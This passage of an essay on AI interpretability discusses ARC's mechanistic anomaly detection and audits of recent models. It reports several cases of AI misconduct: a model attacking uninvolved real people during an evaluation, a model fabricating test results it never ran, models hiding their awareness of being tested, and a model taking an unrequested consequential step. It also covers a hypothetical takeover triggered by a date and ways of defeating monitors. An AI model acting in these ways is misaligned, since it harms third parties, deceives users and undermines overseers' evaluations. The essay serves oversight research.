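Another ARC idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, might avoid this problem. Developers look for cases in which a model gets a good result by a different mechanism from the one that produced good results in training, so they do not have to define the harm they fear.

Xu explained the idea to Filan with a factory that makes widgets. The manager may not know what every defective widget looks like, but if most widgets are good, she can measure them and set aside any with unusual measurements. For an AI system, the measurements would describe how it reasons. Normally, the cameras show healthy people because the people are healthy. If the system hacked the cameras to show healthy people, the picture would look the same but the mechanism behind it would be new. The developer could then take the system offline, even if she couldn't say what was wrong.

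Filan asked about a system that checks the date every day and behaves well until day 50, when it tries to take over. It runs the same check on day 50 as on every other day, so its mechanism arguably never changes. Xu answered that an explanation of its good behavior in training has to include the fact that the check always came out the same way. If training stopped at day 40, that step of the explanation would hold throughout training but fail on day 50, and the failure would count as an anomaly.

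The same rule would raise many false alarms. A system trained only on dates before 2024 will see something new on the first day of 2024, even if no harm is intended. Xu separates an easier problem, where new inputs come from the same source as the training data, from a harder one, where they don't. In the easier problem, if a system has behaved well on a million inputs, only about one later input in a million should need a mechanism that the first million didn't. Developers could flag every new mechanism and get few false alarms, and they could collect more data to get fewer.

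When the world changes, developers have to decide which changes in a model's reasoning count as a new mechanism. Xu hopes that a system that has learned to add will use the same procedure on larger numbers than it has seen, and so raise no alarm. Likewise, an AI journalist could report an unexpected coup using the same methods it uses for other news, and would set off an alarm only if it began to invent facts. Filan was skeptical, because a military commander facing that coup has to think about new problems, as does a person learning a new board game. If "the same mechanism" is defined broadly enough to cover their reasoning, it also covers a system that is always waiting for a chance to take over, both before and after it gets the chance. Xu called this an "extremely valid objection".

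The ARC researcher also listed false alarms among his worries in his reply to Matolcsi. In 2026, Winer wrote that nobody had turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, much less found serious evidence for it. He thinks the method, if it worked, would cure both deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only until it can pursue other aims, and reward hacking, in which it gets high scores by means its developers did not intend. But he cannot say how it would work and has the impression that none of his colleagues can either. Some of them remain optimistic, though ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it studies why models perform well.

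### Why people ask about beliefs and goals

When something goes wrong, people usually want to know more than how likely it was. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software they might use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated too, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

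If the model had sincerely mistaken the people for part of a simulation, its developers might prevent another attack by giving it better information about what is real. If it was only making excuses, better information would not help. Both accounts could fit the same probability of an attack. Gao wants the equivalent of a debugger for cases like this.

ARC could reply that developers should ask for more probabilities, such as how likely the model would be to attack if the instructions proved that the targets were real. A large drop would suggest that a mistaken belief had mattered, and no drop would suggest that it had not. By asking enough questions like this, developers might learn much of what an explanation using the word "believes" would tell them. But someone has to think of the questions, and this one came from the human concept of a mistaken belief.

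A concept explanation needs evidence for the words it uses, because a feature labeled "deception" may not reliably indicate deception. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has a section on the model's "internal conflation of roleplay with deception". If a feature responds to both, a monitor based on it might flag the model whenever it writes dialogue for a villain. Researchers would need to find out when the feature is active and how it affects the output. The false matches and incomplete feature dictionaries of recent years show how difficult that is.

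### What audits have found

Anthropic uses descriptions from natural language autoencoders to check models before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques.

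A more recent example comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Monitoring had flagged some transcripts as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. A Claude-based investigator read them together with descriptions of that version's activations, looking for places where the descriptions differed from or went beyond what the model had written. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns of behavior, and people reviewed the groups.

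In one transcript, the model, which had no tools for running code, wrote two new versions of the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The descriptions of its activations at those words included the phrases "never actually ran it in the session" and "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary".

A reader of the transcript could tell that the report was false, because the model had no way to run the game. The descriptions add evidence that the model represented its report as false when it wrote it, which would make the report more like a lie than a mistake. But the network that writes the descriptions began as a copy of a Claude model, so it might recover the conversation from the activations and infer on its own that no test took place.

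In another transcript, a simulated conversation covering many months, a user had come to depend heavily on the model for emotional support. The model behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and repeatedly recommending friends, family and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned a grader, but at several points the descriptions called the conversation a graded exercise, in one case a "reward-model scoring example". Much later, the model's written reasoning briefly raised the possibility that the whole scenario was a roleplay or a consistency test. That gives the descriptions some independent support, though the model might have begun to suspect a test only then. If the descriptions were right, the good behavior is weaker evidence of how the model would treat a real user.

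Anthropic concluded that neither these cases nor the other patterns indicated a significant problem with the model's aims, and that earlier models had shown similar patterns. The human review gives some protection against errors, but Claude models wrote the descriptions, chose the findings and grouped them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026) criticizes an earlier audit on similar grounds, arguing that when evaluators come largely from one family of models, their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions.

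Anthropic has also used internal readings to measure how often a model acts on the belief that it is being tested. A judge model scores each audit transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means the readings connect the belief to a definite choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of its transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The essay's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this belief changes the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

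Developers need to know how often Mythos 5.2 would misbehave if it took every situation to be real. Finding the concept does not give them that rate, and the CHIVE experiments had already shown that descriptions of activations did not help predict what changes a model's ordinary behavior. ARC hopes to calculate numbers of this kind, but for now developers can only approximate them by experiment, as Anthropic did with its steering vector for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

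### Which distinctions matter

A commenter on *Returning to ARC* objected that even if ARC could explain every part of a model, the explanation would contain countless distinctions without showing which of them matter morally. The commenter compared a model to an employee. To judge whether an employee did what a manager intended, one needs to know the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, how the action affected other people, and whether the employee could have asked for clarification. Following the request literally might be helpful in one case and negligent in another, depending mostly on facts outside the employee's mind.

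The commenter accepts that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about narrower questions, such as whether a system used data it had no right to use or took an irreversible step without confirmation. These questions can be answered because people have already decided what counts as a violation.

Winer acknowledges much of this. ARC's plan requires a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs or their consequences, and he considers choosing this function the most neglected part of the plan. He favors an AI system that helps its user according to the user's present preferences and leaves hard questions to the user's future judgment. But such a system could get a good score by influencing that judgment instead of improving the world, and ARC would need a technical way to distinguish the two. Christiano's question about an investigation also depends on human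 judgment, since "horribly wrong" means whatever the investigators would consider horribly wrong.

The objection applies to concept explanations too. The audit of Mythos 5.1 found a pattern in which the model took a consequential step its user had not asked for, while its activations represented the user as having approved. Even if that description is accurate, people can't tell from it how serious the mistake was or whether the user would have minded. They have to judge that from facts about the user and the consequences.

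The two kinds of explanation require this judgment at different times. To get an estimate from ARC's method, people have to specify what they are worried about before the calculation begins. A readable description can draw their attention to a wrong that nobody had thought to specify, such as an invented test of a browser game, and they can judge it afterward. This is an advantage of concept explanations when the descriptions are correct. The advantage is smaller in an audit where a Claude model chooses which descriptions to show people, because the model then makes part of the judgment about what matters.
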